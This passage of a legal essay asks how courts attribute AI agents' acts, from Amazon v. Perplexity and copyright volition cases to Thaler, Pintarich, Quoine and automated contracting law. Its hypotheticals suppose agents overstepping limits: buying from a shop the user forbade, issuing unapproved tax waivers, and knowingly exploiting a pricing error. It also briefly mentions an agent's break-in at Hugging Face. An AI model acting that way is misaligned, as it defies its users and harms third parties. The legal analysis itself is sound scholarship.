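Amazon is already disputing the facts. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September 2026 accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers did more than the panel believed, it could win on the question of access without a change in the law.

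### A shop the user never named

In August Amazon asked a larger panel of eleven Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal, and it offered a different example, in which a user simply asks for paper towels. In Amazon's account, Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then sends the Assistant to the Amazon store, where it presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through secured pages. The traffic still passes through the user's computer, but the user has not directed the Assistant to do anything on Amazon.com in particular. Amazon concluded that the user had never chosen to visit the store and that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions."

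Amazon's argument goes too far in the other direction. The customer asked for paper towels and left an Amazon password where the agent could use it. The model, not a Perplexity employee, decided that these towels should come from Amazon. Amazon treated the model's choice as the developer's act, just as the panel had treated it as the user's, but neither had shown that the party it named made the choice.

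The user is still the better candidate here. The user set the goal, and picking a shop is a permitted way to reach it, like the coffee agent's choice of supplier. People who send someone out for paper towels usually accept that the person will enter a shop. This is a reason to attribute the visit to the user, but it doesn't show that the user chose to make it.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place. The refusal is weak evidence about any one argument in the petition, since appeals courts rehear few cases en banc and can refuse for many reasons. Amazon also objected on procedural grounds that the panel had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's order, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*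 (2026).

### A standing goal, and a forbidden shop

Suppose next that the user tells the agent to keep the house supplied with paper towels and goes to bed. At three in the morning the agent finds a low price and places an order. A standing order at a bank also pays out while the customer sleeps, and nobody doubts that the payment is the customer's. But the customer chose the payee and the amount in advance, while this user chose only the goal. It is still true that the Assistant relies on the user's direction, but that direction determines less of the outcome with each choice the agent makes before the user next looks.

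Warnings also become a problem when an agent works unattended. In September Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and customers who sent it shopping saw a notice that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". A customer at the keyboard can read the notice and stop, but when the agent runs overnight, only the agent encounters it. If the agent carries on, the customer has defied a warning without knowing there was one. The argument from traffic also fails if the agent runs on the developer's own servers, as an overnight agent may well do, since a closed laptop cannot run a browser.

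Suppose finally that an agent, unlike those above, does something its user has forbidden. The user says, "Anywhere but Amazon," but the agent finds the towels cheapest at Amazon, logs in with a saved password and buys them. If the developer had not authorised this either, it is model-initiated conduct, and Smith's steps lead to an odd result. Under them, the Assistant cannot access Amazon because it is not a person, and Perplexity did not access Amazon because its servers only sent instructions to a browser on someone else's machine. That leaves the user, who had expressly ruled the visit out. A court could still say that the user accessed Amazon, but only in the sense that the user owned the laptop, and the claim would probably fail anyway because the Act separately requires intention.

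A court would do better to rely on the possibility Smith left open, that a developer may control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains entry. Of the two influences he mentioned, the user's direction now points the other way, and only the instructions from Perplexity's servers remain. Those instructions are hard to call "control", because a model generated them, no employee saw them, and Perplexity may have been as surprised as the customer. But unless a court is willing to call them that, it may have to conclude that nobody covered by the Act accessed Amazon, even though the customer's account was used to buy paper towels there.

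In the attacks on real targets described earlier, a court could quite easily attribute the entry into Hugging Face to OpenAI, because no separate user or customer's laptop was involved. The difficulty would be deciding whether OpenAI entered *intentionally*.

### Copyright and the person who presses the button

Copyright courts have faced a similar question since the 1990s. Copying a protected work can infringe copyright even if the copier meant no harm, so it matters who made the copy. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of Scientology posted some of the church's texts to an online discussion group. Netcom, an internet provider, passed the posts along, and its computers automatically stored copies. A federal judge in California held that Netcom had not directly infringed, because direct infringement required "some element of volition or causation", which was missing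 when somebody else used the company's system to make a copy. The judge compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it.

This became known as the volitional-conduct rule, and its most famous application is the *Cablevision* case of 2008. Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder that stored each customer's recordings on the company's own hard drives instead of in a box under the television. Film studios and television networks argued that Cablevision would be making the copies. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, held that the customer made them by choosing a programme and pressing the button, just as with a home video recorder.

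In comments added to McCarthy's post, Goldman says he uses *Cablevision* to teach students that courts still struggle to say who takes the legally significant action online. The comparison helps Perplexity in one respect. It did not matter to the Second Circuit that the hard drives were in Cablevision's building, and by that logic it should not matter much whether an agent's browser runs on the user's laptop or in a data centre. However, the *Cablevision* rule concerns who decides to act, whereas the Ninth Circuit's ruling mostly concerns whose computer gains access.

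The rule suits AI agents less well in another respect. The Second Circuit contrasted a customer who commands a machine, which obeys automatically, with one who asks a human employee to make a copy, where the employee operates the machine by their own will. An agent told to record tonight's film is close to the obedient machine, but one told to build up a collection of good documentaries has to choose which ones to copy and where to find them. No human pressed a button for any particular documentary. An employee who did this work would have made the copies, but the agent is not a person, so a strict reading of the rule leaves no direct infringer. A looser reading attributes the copies to the last human who pressed anything, who is again the user.

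Such a gap matters less in copyright law, which has a second route to liability. The judge in *Netcom* let a claim for contributory infringement continue, because the church had warned Netcom about the posts and Netcom might have knowingly failed to act. A company that did not make the copy may still be liable for helping with the infringement or ignoring it. A company can also be treated as acting when a user presses the button. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming broadcast television through thousands of tiny antennas was itself performing the programmes, even though each stream began only when a subscriber asked for it. The majority reasoned that Aereo was so similar to a cable company that this difference did not matter.

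Goldman also recalls a case more like Perplexity's. In a 2007 lawsuit, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers quickly buy scarce seats. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG relayed their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG so that fewer would be blocked. If so, RMG did much more than supply the software. Goldman expects courts after the Perplexity ruling to look closely at exactly how a developer helps its users, and to treat the developer as the actor once that help crosses a "currently invisible line." That approach would reconcile the cases, but it would also lead to inconsistent results and expensive litigation.

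### When a vendor takes over its customer's job

A federal judge in the same California court as Chesney drew such a line in employment law. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, but federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and also to their agents, in the old legal sense of people or companies that act on another's behalf.

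In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over to Workday a job they traditionally did themselves, rejecting some applicants and moving others forward, and that its software took part in the decision rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had looked at the application. Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the allegations were true, and she did not find that anyone had discriminated.

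Lin's approach gives weight to the software's initiative in a way that the Ninth Circuit's does not. She sees a stronger case for holding a vendor responsible when its software decides more. Under Smith's reasoning, the Assistant could decide a great deal without making Perplexity the one who accessed Amazon, as long as the traffic went through the user's browser and Perplexity had no further kind of control. The difference comes largely from the statutes. Congress wrote "agent" into the discrimination laws, and courts tend to read those laws generously because they exist to protect people. The hacking law doesn't use the word in defining the offence, and people who break it can go to prison.

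*Mobley* would still be an imperfect guide to conduct that no person asked for. Lin's reasoning depends on delegation, and employers had delegated the screening of applicants. If the software had started asking applicants' current bosses about the applicants' loyalty, it would have been doing something no employer had delegated, and it would be harder to argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Mobley would then have to argue that Workday had acted on its own account, through software it built and ran. He could at least make that argument, because Workday is a legal person and a court can hold it responsible without first treating the software as one.

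The Workday case also shows that more than one party can do the same act, contrary to what the Perplexity dispute might suggest. Treating Workday as an agent does not release the employers from liability, and a rejected applicant may have claims against both. The word "whoever" does not rule out two people accessing the same computer with the same click. Smith found that the user accessed the computer and that Perplexity did not, but the first finding does not establish the second, for which he needed the facts about Perplexity's servers.

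Who counts as the actor also matters for the user. Smith observed in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service, and Constantin describes both the block on Muse and the amended complaint as relying on contract law. Customers have agreed to those terms. If they are the ones who access the store whenever an agent goes there, a person who asked only for paper towels may breach a contract because the agent picked that store.

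## Authorship, invention and official decisions that require a human mind

In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the user, rather than the Assistant, as the one who had accessed Amazon. Other legal rules also exclude the AI but don't put a person in its place. If no human mind lies behind a picture, an invention or an official letter, the law may give it no effect.

### A picture without an author

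In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed an AI system he had built, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused the application because no human had created the picture. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026, as the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik reported in *In two new court cases*.

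Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the appeals court, relied on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act does not define "author", but many of its rules make sense only for humans. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, for example, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Millett came closest to the question of initiative when she discussed joint works, whose authors must intend to merge their contributions. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," she wrote.

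Lawyers will probably quote that sentence in other disputes, but it was a remark about one statutory definition, and Millett cited no evidence about how AI systems work. She also said that none of these rules was by itself a condition of authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, could be authors even though the law did not let them own their copyrights.

Millett also quoted a 1978 report by a commission that had advised Congress on copyright and computers. The report called the computer "an inert instrument" that is "capable of doing only what it is directed to do", which is very close to Lovelace's note. If that were true of the Creativity Machine, Thaler would have directed the picture and might well have been its author. But Millett used the report only to show what Congress had understood by "author" in the 1970s, and she accepted Thaler's statement that no human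 had contributed to the picture. She therefore accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the factual claim behind the tool premise was false, and Thaler lost because the machine was not human.

An article from AEI, an American think tank, objects that the trial judge assumed machines "only slavishly emulate their programmers". That may be a fair reading of the trial judge's language, but Millett's decision does not depend on that assumption.

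Thaler made two arguments for treating himself, a legal person, as the author. He first argued that the machine was his employee, since the Act allows an employer to be "considered the author" of an employee's work. Millett replied that this rule transfers rights in something a human has created, and the machine's work carried no such rights. He then argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because he had not properly raised it with the Copyright Office.

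People who use AI can therefore still be authors, but the Copyright Office looks at what they did. A commentary from Wolters Kluwer underestimates this scrutiny when it predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, because applicants can name the person who operated the system. Mukherjee and Chang describe two of the Office's decisions. Kristina Kashtanova wrote an eighteen-page comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. The Office protected her text and her arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures. Jason Allen said he used at least 624 prompts to make an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the parts the AI had generated. Allen sued in 2024.

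Other countries are readier to find a human author. The Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image in 2023 because the user's detailed prompts and adjustments amounted to an "intellectual investment". A British statute of 1988 goes further and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Under that statute, Thaler could have argued that he was the author without showing that he had chosen anything in the picture.

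### Inventions and the test of conception

Thaler had already lost a similar case about patents. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), he named another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a flashing light beacon and a drinks container with a fractal shape. He said neither he nor anyone else met the usual criteria for an inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that an inventor must be human. The Patent Act calls inventors "individuals", a word that ordinarily means people.

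The US Patent and Trademark Office built on this decision in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced its 2024 guidance. It calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and databases. An AI system may generate ideas, but a human must have conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, so a general goal or research plan is not enough.

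The 2024 guidance borrowed the test that courts use for joint inventors. Under that test, each person must make a significant contribution but need not have conceived the whole invention. The new guidance limits the test to cases with more than one human, so someone who works alone with an AI must have conceived the whole invention.

The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see this as only a change of emphasis under a new administration, although it sounds stricter. They write that the case law is the same and that the Office wants its examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. The Office also presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so an examiner will rarely have a reason to ask what the AI did.

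Comparing an AI agent to a laboratory instrument is of little help in deciding who invented something, because an agent can produce a finished design and a microscope cannot. Suppose an office manager asks an agent for a coffee lid that doesn't leak, and the agent returns a finished design that nobody had thought of. The manager had a goal, which is not conception. Reading the design gives the manager the complete idea, but a person who learns of an invention from a colleague does not become its inventor by understanding it. If nobody conceived the lid, nobody can truthfully claim to have invented it. In practice the manager may get the patent anyway, and may keep it unless somebody challenges it in court.

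### A tax letter that decided nothing

Australian judges required a human mind in a case about tax rather than creativity. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which he asked the office to waive. An officer, named by the court as Celantano, agreed to let him pay the tax by a later date while the office considered that request. Celantano entered some details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template and sent it before he had read it.

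In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

All three judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. Neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter did not express a decision. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

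Justice Duncan Kerr disagreed on both points. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. He reasoned that an official who signs a dictated letter without noticing the typist's mistake has still made a decision, and that Celantano was in the same position. Kerr also thought the requirement of a mental process was becoming "an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

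The template showed no initiative. Accountants Daily reported that the system did not let the officer change the wording or the interest calculation, so the troublesome sentence came from whoever had set it up. But the majority's test does not depend on how the letter went wrong. If a tax office told an AI agent to prepare drafts for officials to approve, and the agent sent a taxpayer a waiver without approval, there would again be no mental process and no decision.

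Kerr's test might not help that taxpayer either. He relied heavily on the fact that an officer with authority had deliberately created the letter. No officer deliberately creates an unauthorised waiver issued by an AI agent, though it may look just as official to the person who receives it. Parliament can prevent this problem through legislation. Kerr cited Australia's business names law, which treats a computer program's decisions as the agency's. An agency under such a law would find it much harder to argue that nobody had decided, although a court might still find the decision unlawful.

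### Nobody's property and somebody's liability

Someone can be legally responsible for an AI agent's output even if nobody owns it. Suppose the office manager's agent draws a mascot that nobody asked for, and the company prints it on its coffee cups. In the United States, the company probably has no copyright it could use to stop a rival from using the drawing. But if the mascot copies another firm's cartoon character, the company may have to pay that firm.

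Federal judge Jed Rakoff reached a comparable result in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, who expected to face fraud charges, had discussed his defence with Claude, and his lawyers argued that the conversations were confidential, like those between lawyer and client. Rakoff rejected this, Hiltzik reports, partly because that protection requires "a trusting human relationship". Claude's replies did not count as a lawyer's advice, but the FBI could still seize them as documents in Heppner's possession.

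Thaler complained of such a mismatch in his patent case, pointing out that the law accepts non-humans as infringers. Judge Leonard Stark answered that this "does not tell us anything" about whether they can also be inventors, as quoted by Law & Crime. He was logically right, because patents and liability serve different purposes. A patent or copyright lets its owner stop other people from doing something, and the public accepts this to get more inventions and works. Liability shifts a loss that has already happened, ideally to someone who could have prevented it. A court can therefore sensibly decide that a picture needs no reward while still making someone pay for the damage it causes.

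Millett's argument from incentives is weaker. She noted that the Creativity Machine does not respond to incentives. It does not respond to the threat of damages either, but liability still influences the people who build and use machines, and copyright could reward the same people. Her better answer was that they can already get copyright in what they create with an AI's help, and that Congress should decide whether they need more protection.

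Animal law is a useful check because it often gives an owner the benefit as well as the burden. A farmer who pays for the corn a cow has eaten also owns its calf, without needing any creative or inventive role in producing it. But the law has to choose an owner for the calf because two farmers cannot both raise it, whereas a picture can safely have no owner because any number of people can use it at once. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of animals as authors in 2018, when it rejected a copyright claim on behalf of a monkey that had photographed itself.

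The inconsistency is real when one party gives two accounts of the same event. A company cannot credibly tell the Copyright Office that it controlled every detail of the mascot and then tell a court that the agent copied the cartoon by itself. Such statements can have lasting consequences. Thaler lost because he had described his picture as the machine's autonomous work.

*Pintarich* is harder to defend by appeal to different purposes. Thaler was denied copyright because a machine had made the picture, and the public could use it freely. The tax office's software produced a promise, and the office did not have to keep it because no official had meant to make one. Under the same rule, an automated demand for money would not count as a decision either if nobody had thought about it, but people tend to pay official demands. Mukherjee and Chang recount an Australian inquiry's finding that the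 government had used an automated system to raise more than 400,000 unlawful welfare debts. Anyone challenging such a demand for lack of a mental process must find out what officials were thinking, and the agency holds most of that evidence. The separate rules that hold organisations to the contracts and statements their machines produce might have helped Pintarich more, but he raised them too late.

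### Two proofs and two bylines

Mathematicians have been arguing about authorship with much less money at stake. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same conjecture within hours of each other in late November 2026. Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979 that two classes of computing problems, called VP and VNP, are different. According to an earlier Quanta article, *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

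Under Millett's ruling, neither byline would decide who owns the text. Claude cannot be an author, and a company can be "considered" one only if a human created the work. The copyright therefore depends on what people at each company wrote or shaped. Anyone may use the theorem, because copyright does not cover ideas.

The bylines do differ in who appears answerable for mistakes. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that such agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Scientists who use them should supervise them, disclose what the agents did and answer questions about the results. Unlike Claude, a company can at least do these things. Anthropic's byline may still be more informative if the model found the proof, since it shows readers where the ideas came from.

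Even Anthropic's practice varies. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November and presented it as his own work with Claude. The difference may reflect how much he contributed, but readers cannot tell from a byline alone.

### Whether anyone can separate the contributions

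Mukherjee and Chang argue that with modern agents the question often has no answer. They attribute this to "fluid agency", meaning behaviour that is partly random, depends on earlier exchanges and adapts to the user. Their example is a legal scholar who has often asked a research agent about comparative constitutional law. The agent begins to add foreign cases unasked. The idea might be the agent's, since nobody requested it, or the scholar's, since the agent inferred it from the scholar's habits. The scholar then reads the cases and asks new questions, which change what the agent does next.

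They think better records would not solve this, because a log shows what went in and what came out but not where an idea came from. They propose that when nobody can trace the origin after reasonable efforts, courts should treat human and machine contributions as equivalent. The person who orchestrated the work would receive the copyright or the status of inventor, even if the AI had supplied the crucial insight. For injuries, they would replace the search for a cause with strict liability or no-fault compensation.

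One objection is that courts routinely divide mixed contributions. They split damages between careless drivers and decide which members of a research team count as inventors, without tracing each idea to its source. An approximate division is usually good enough. The Copyright Office also separated human from AI contributions in *Zarya of the Dawn*.

Mukherjee and Chang have a partial answer. Two people who write a song together can share the copyright even if nobody can tell who wrote which line. When a person and an AI do the same, the AI cannot take a share, and the person may lose the whole claim, as Allen did at the Copyright Office. But the problem comes from the rule about the machine's part, not from mixing alone. Legislators could change that rule, as Britain's did, without accepting that contributions are impossible to separate. The proposal also brings back the problem it is meant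 to avoid, because a court must first decide whether the origin is untraceable.

The argument is weakest when an agent does what its instructions forbid, which is the conduct that matters most to the tool premise. The agent's contribution is then easier to tell apart from the person's than when the two work closely towards something the person wants. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, no long collaboration with a user had made it unclear who proposed the break-in.

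## Contracts and statements made by machines

Joseph Pintarich could not hold the Australian tax office to its computer-generated letter, because no official had made a decision about the interest he owed. Courts do, however, regularly hold businesses that automate their dealings to contracts that nobody at the company had read, often without deciding whether anyone intended them.

### An insurance policy revived by computer

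Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12.45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to the local agent of his insurer, State Farm, and told the agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or the time he had received the payment. Staff entered the payment into a computer, which reinstated the policy from 12.01 a.m. that Saturday, shortly before the accident.

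In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm refused to pay and denied that it had waived its right to refuse cover. It argued that a waiver requires a party to give up a known right intentionally, and that here a computer had simply followed its routine. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled against the company. Judge Murrah reasoned that a computer follows the information and directions its programmers supply, and wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

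The ruling rests on more human conduct than that line suggests. By Monday 6 October, a claims adjuster and a superintendent knew about the accident and doubted that Bockhorst was covered. The company still mailed him the reinstated policy on 10 October and did not disavow it until 18 November. Murrah treated the claims staff's knowledge and the computer's actions together as an intentional waiver, although no employee had decided to cover the accident.

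Still, Murrah could point to people who had made mistakes. Suppose an AI agent had the whole file and an instruction to refuse such cases, but reinstated the policy anyway. State Farm would probably still have had to pay, but Murrah would have needed a different reason.

### Statutes for "electronic agents"

In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that somebody uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review, so the term covers both simple ordering scripts and AI agents.

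In their official comment, the commissioners answered the objection that nobody had intended such a contract: "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine." They had in mind a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer, each following conditions set in advance. People chose those conditions, even though nobody sees the order, so the comment fairly describes what they intended.

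That does not fairly describe every automated contract. Evidence can disprove a finding about intention, but a rule of attribution applies whatever anyone intended. Section 9 is such a rule. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was "the act of the person", which, the commissioners explained, includes anything done by that person's electronic agent. The finding and the rule both attribute the carmaker's order to the same company. If an AI agent orders something its user has prohibited, only the rule attributes the order to the user.

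The commissioners justified the rule by saying that a tool has "no independent volition of its own". But they added that AI might one day produce electronic agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether such agents should still bind their users.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act leaves the question of attribution to other law.

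### Ether at 250 times the market price

A court may still have to ask what someone was thinking, for example when one party says the contract was a mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind mattered when two computer systems traded with each other.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders there, the constant offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April few offers were left. Quoine's platform then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.

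That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on the other offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed most of the software, had given it a fallback price so it could keep running if those offers disappeared. He first set a very high number, then 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally 10. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for roughly 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.4. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

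Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court may still set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2, however, knew about the trades while they were happening.

Four of the five judges looked to Boonen's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so they could trace its output back to the person who programmed it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 against the unexpected, and the majority agreed. They would also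 have counted anything he learned after writing the program but before the trades, so a programmer who discovers that others are making a mistake cannot leave the program running to exploit it.

The majority also held that the buyers had not been mistaken about any term of the contracts. Their orders had gone in at the best available price, and the software on both sides had worked as designed. Their mistake was to assume that Quoine's platform would not fail. The majority accepted that the lack of a mistake about terms might be enough to defeat part of the defence, so the programmer test was not essential to the whole result.

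Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 largely answered that question the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought that people who trade by computer do not accept the risk of every absurd result, because computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a chance to review each contract, and that a court should not give them one afterwards.

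### When nobody specified the output

Boonen had typed in the number 10, so B2C2's opponents could ask him why he chose it. When an AI agent offers a price, nobody has typed it in, so there is nobody to ask in the same way. The trial judge had expected this problem and wrote that the law would have to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* focuses on AI systems whose output can vary. But the programmer test depends on somebody having specified the output, and it does not matter much whether the output varies. A company can set a language model always to pick the most likely next word, so that it gives practically the same reply to the same prompt, although no programmer chose that reply. A program that draws lottery numbers gives different results each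 time, but its programmer specified exactly how it draws them.

A court could instead consider what other people knew. The user's knowledge can matter, since a user who finds out that an agent is exploiting pricing errors and lets it continue is like the programmer who leaves a program running. But suppose that a shop's pricing software lists a £900 coffee machine at £9, and a company's agent writes in its reasoning trace that the price must be an error, then orders five. If an employee had done this, the shop could cancel the order, because the employee's knowledge would count as the company's. With the agent, no person knew, so the programmer test would let the company keep the machines, and businesses could profit from other people's mistakes by buying through agents.

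Mance's test avoids this result, because any reasonable buyer would have recognised the error. But it makes contracts less certain, since one automated sale may lead to others before anyone looks. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges. To address this, Mance would let judges refuse to undo a contract if undoing it would harm an innocent third party.

### The United Nations model law

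UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 and published it with a guide in 2025. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Under article 7, a system's action is attributed using the procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and a court cannot reject that attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

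To identify that person, a court looks for whoever has the strongest link to the action. It may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing at each step.

UNCITRAL's guide calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality", but it does not claim that their users intend everything they do. It explains that attribution identifies the person behind an output and leaves liability and states of mind to other rules. The drafters considered a provision on how to establish what a user knew or intended, then left this to judges. Article 7 would therefore not help a court decide whose knowledge counts in a case like *Quoine*.

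Article 8, which countries may leave out, comes closest to dealing with model-initiated conduct. It prevents one party from relying on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it. The article covers unexpected actions caused by programming errors or outside interference, as well as unexpected actions by systems that are working as designed.

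Because the second condition includes what a party should have known, it resembles Mance's test and would probably let the shop refuse to supply coffee machines at £9. But UNCITRAL does not specify when the party must have had reason to know. The judges in *Quoine* disagreed on much the same point, since B2C2 knew nothing during the trades but understood at once the next morning. The first condition may also become harder to meet as more AI agents exceed their instructions, because fewer companies will be able to argue that they could not have expected it.

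Businesses can agree on their own rules about unexpected actions, and UNCITRAL encourages this. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

### Whether anyone has really agreed

Some scholars doubt that two AI systems can make a contract. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* summarises and disputes an article by James Toomey that criticises the objective theory of contract. Under that theory, an agreement depends on what people's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable observer, whatever they privately thought. In the standard American case, *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a court made a man sell his farm even though he said he had signed the agreement as a joke.

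Toomey imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. A reasonable observer would see a deal, so under the objective theory a court should enforce it. Toomey finds this absurd because nobody means anything by the words, just as nobody would if clouds happened to form a sentence. He adds that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, all concern people with minds. He concludes that the objective theory is a rule of evidence. Judges look at outward signs because these show what people agreed to more reliably than a party's later account. He would still enforce an agreement between two people to accept whatever a model produces.

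Hoffman accepts most of the theory but thinks the example is too easy, because in a real dispute somebody deployed the agent and somebody else relied on it. He describes a company whose purchasing agent makes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause requiring the company to cover certain types of its suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff take delivery and pay the invoices as usual. The company had authorised the agent but not these terms. Hoffman argues that the electronic-agent statutes attribute the agent's acts to the company, and fears that a defence of "my agent did it, not me" would encourage companies to use agents more aggressively.

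Toomey is right that nobody at the company agreed to the clause. The statutes do not show otherwise, because legislators can attribute an act to someone without finding that they agreed to it, and E-SIGN does not even attribute the act. But Hoffman has the better argument about what courts should do. A supplier who has shipped goods has relied on the order, and Toomey himself recognises that protecting people who rely on promises is one reason to enforce them. His objection is stronger if no one has relied on the deal, or if the supplier could tell that no person would have accepted the clause.

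In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay avoid the dispute by redefining intent. They argue that legal intent was never simply a description of someone's mental state, and that in automated contracting the decision to deploy the system provides the intent. For most purchases, this gives the same result as a rule of attribution. But the approach is risky when an agent disobeys, because a company that deploys an agent with a clear prohibition has shown that it intended the opposite of what the agent did.

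### Chatbots that promise and chatbots that defame

Companies also have to answer for statements that none of their staff wrote. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could claim the discount after travelling, but the airline's policy required passengers to apply beforehand. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was "responsible for all the information on its website", as quoted by GZERO Media.

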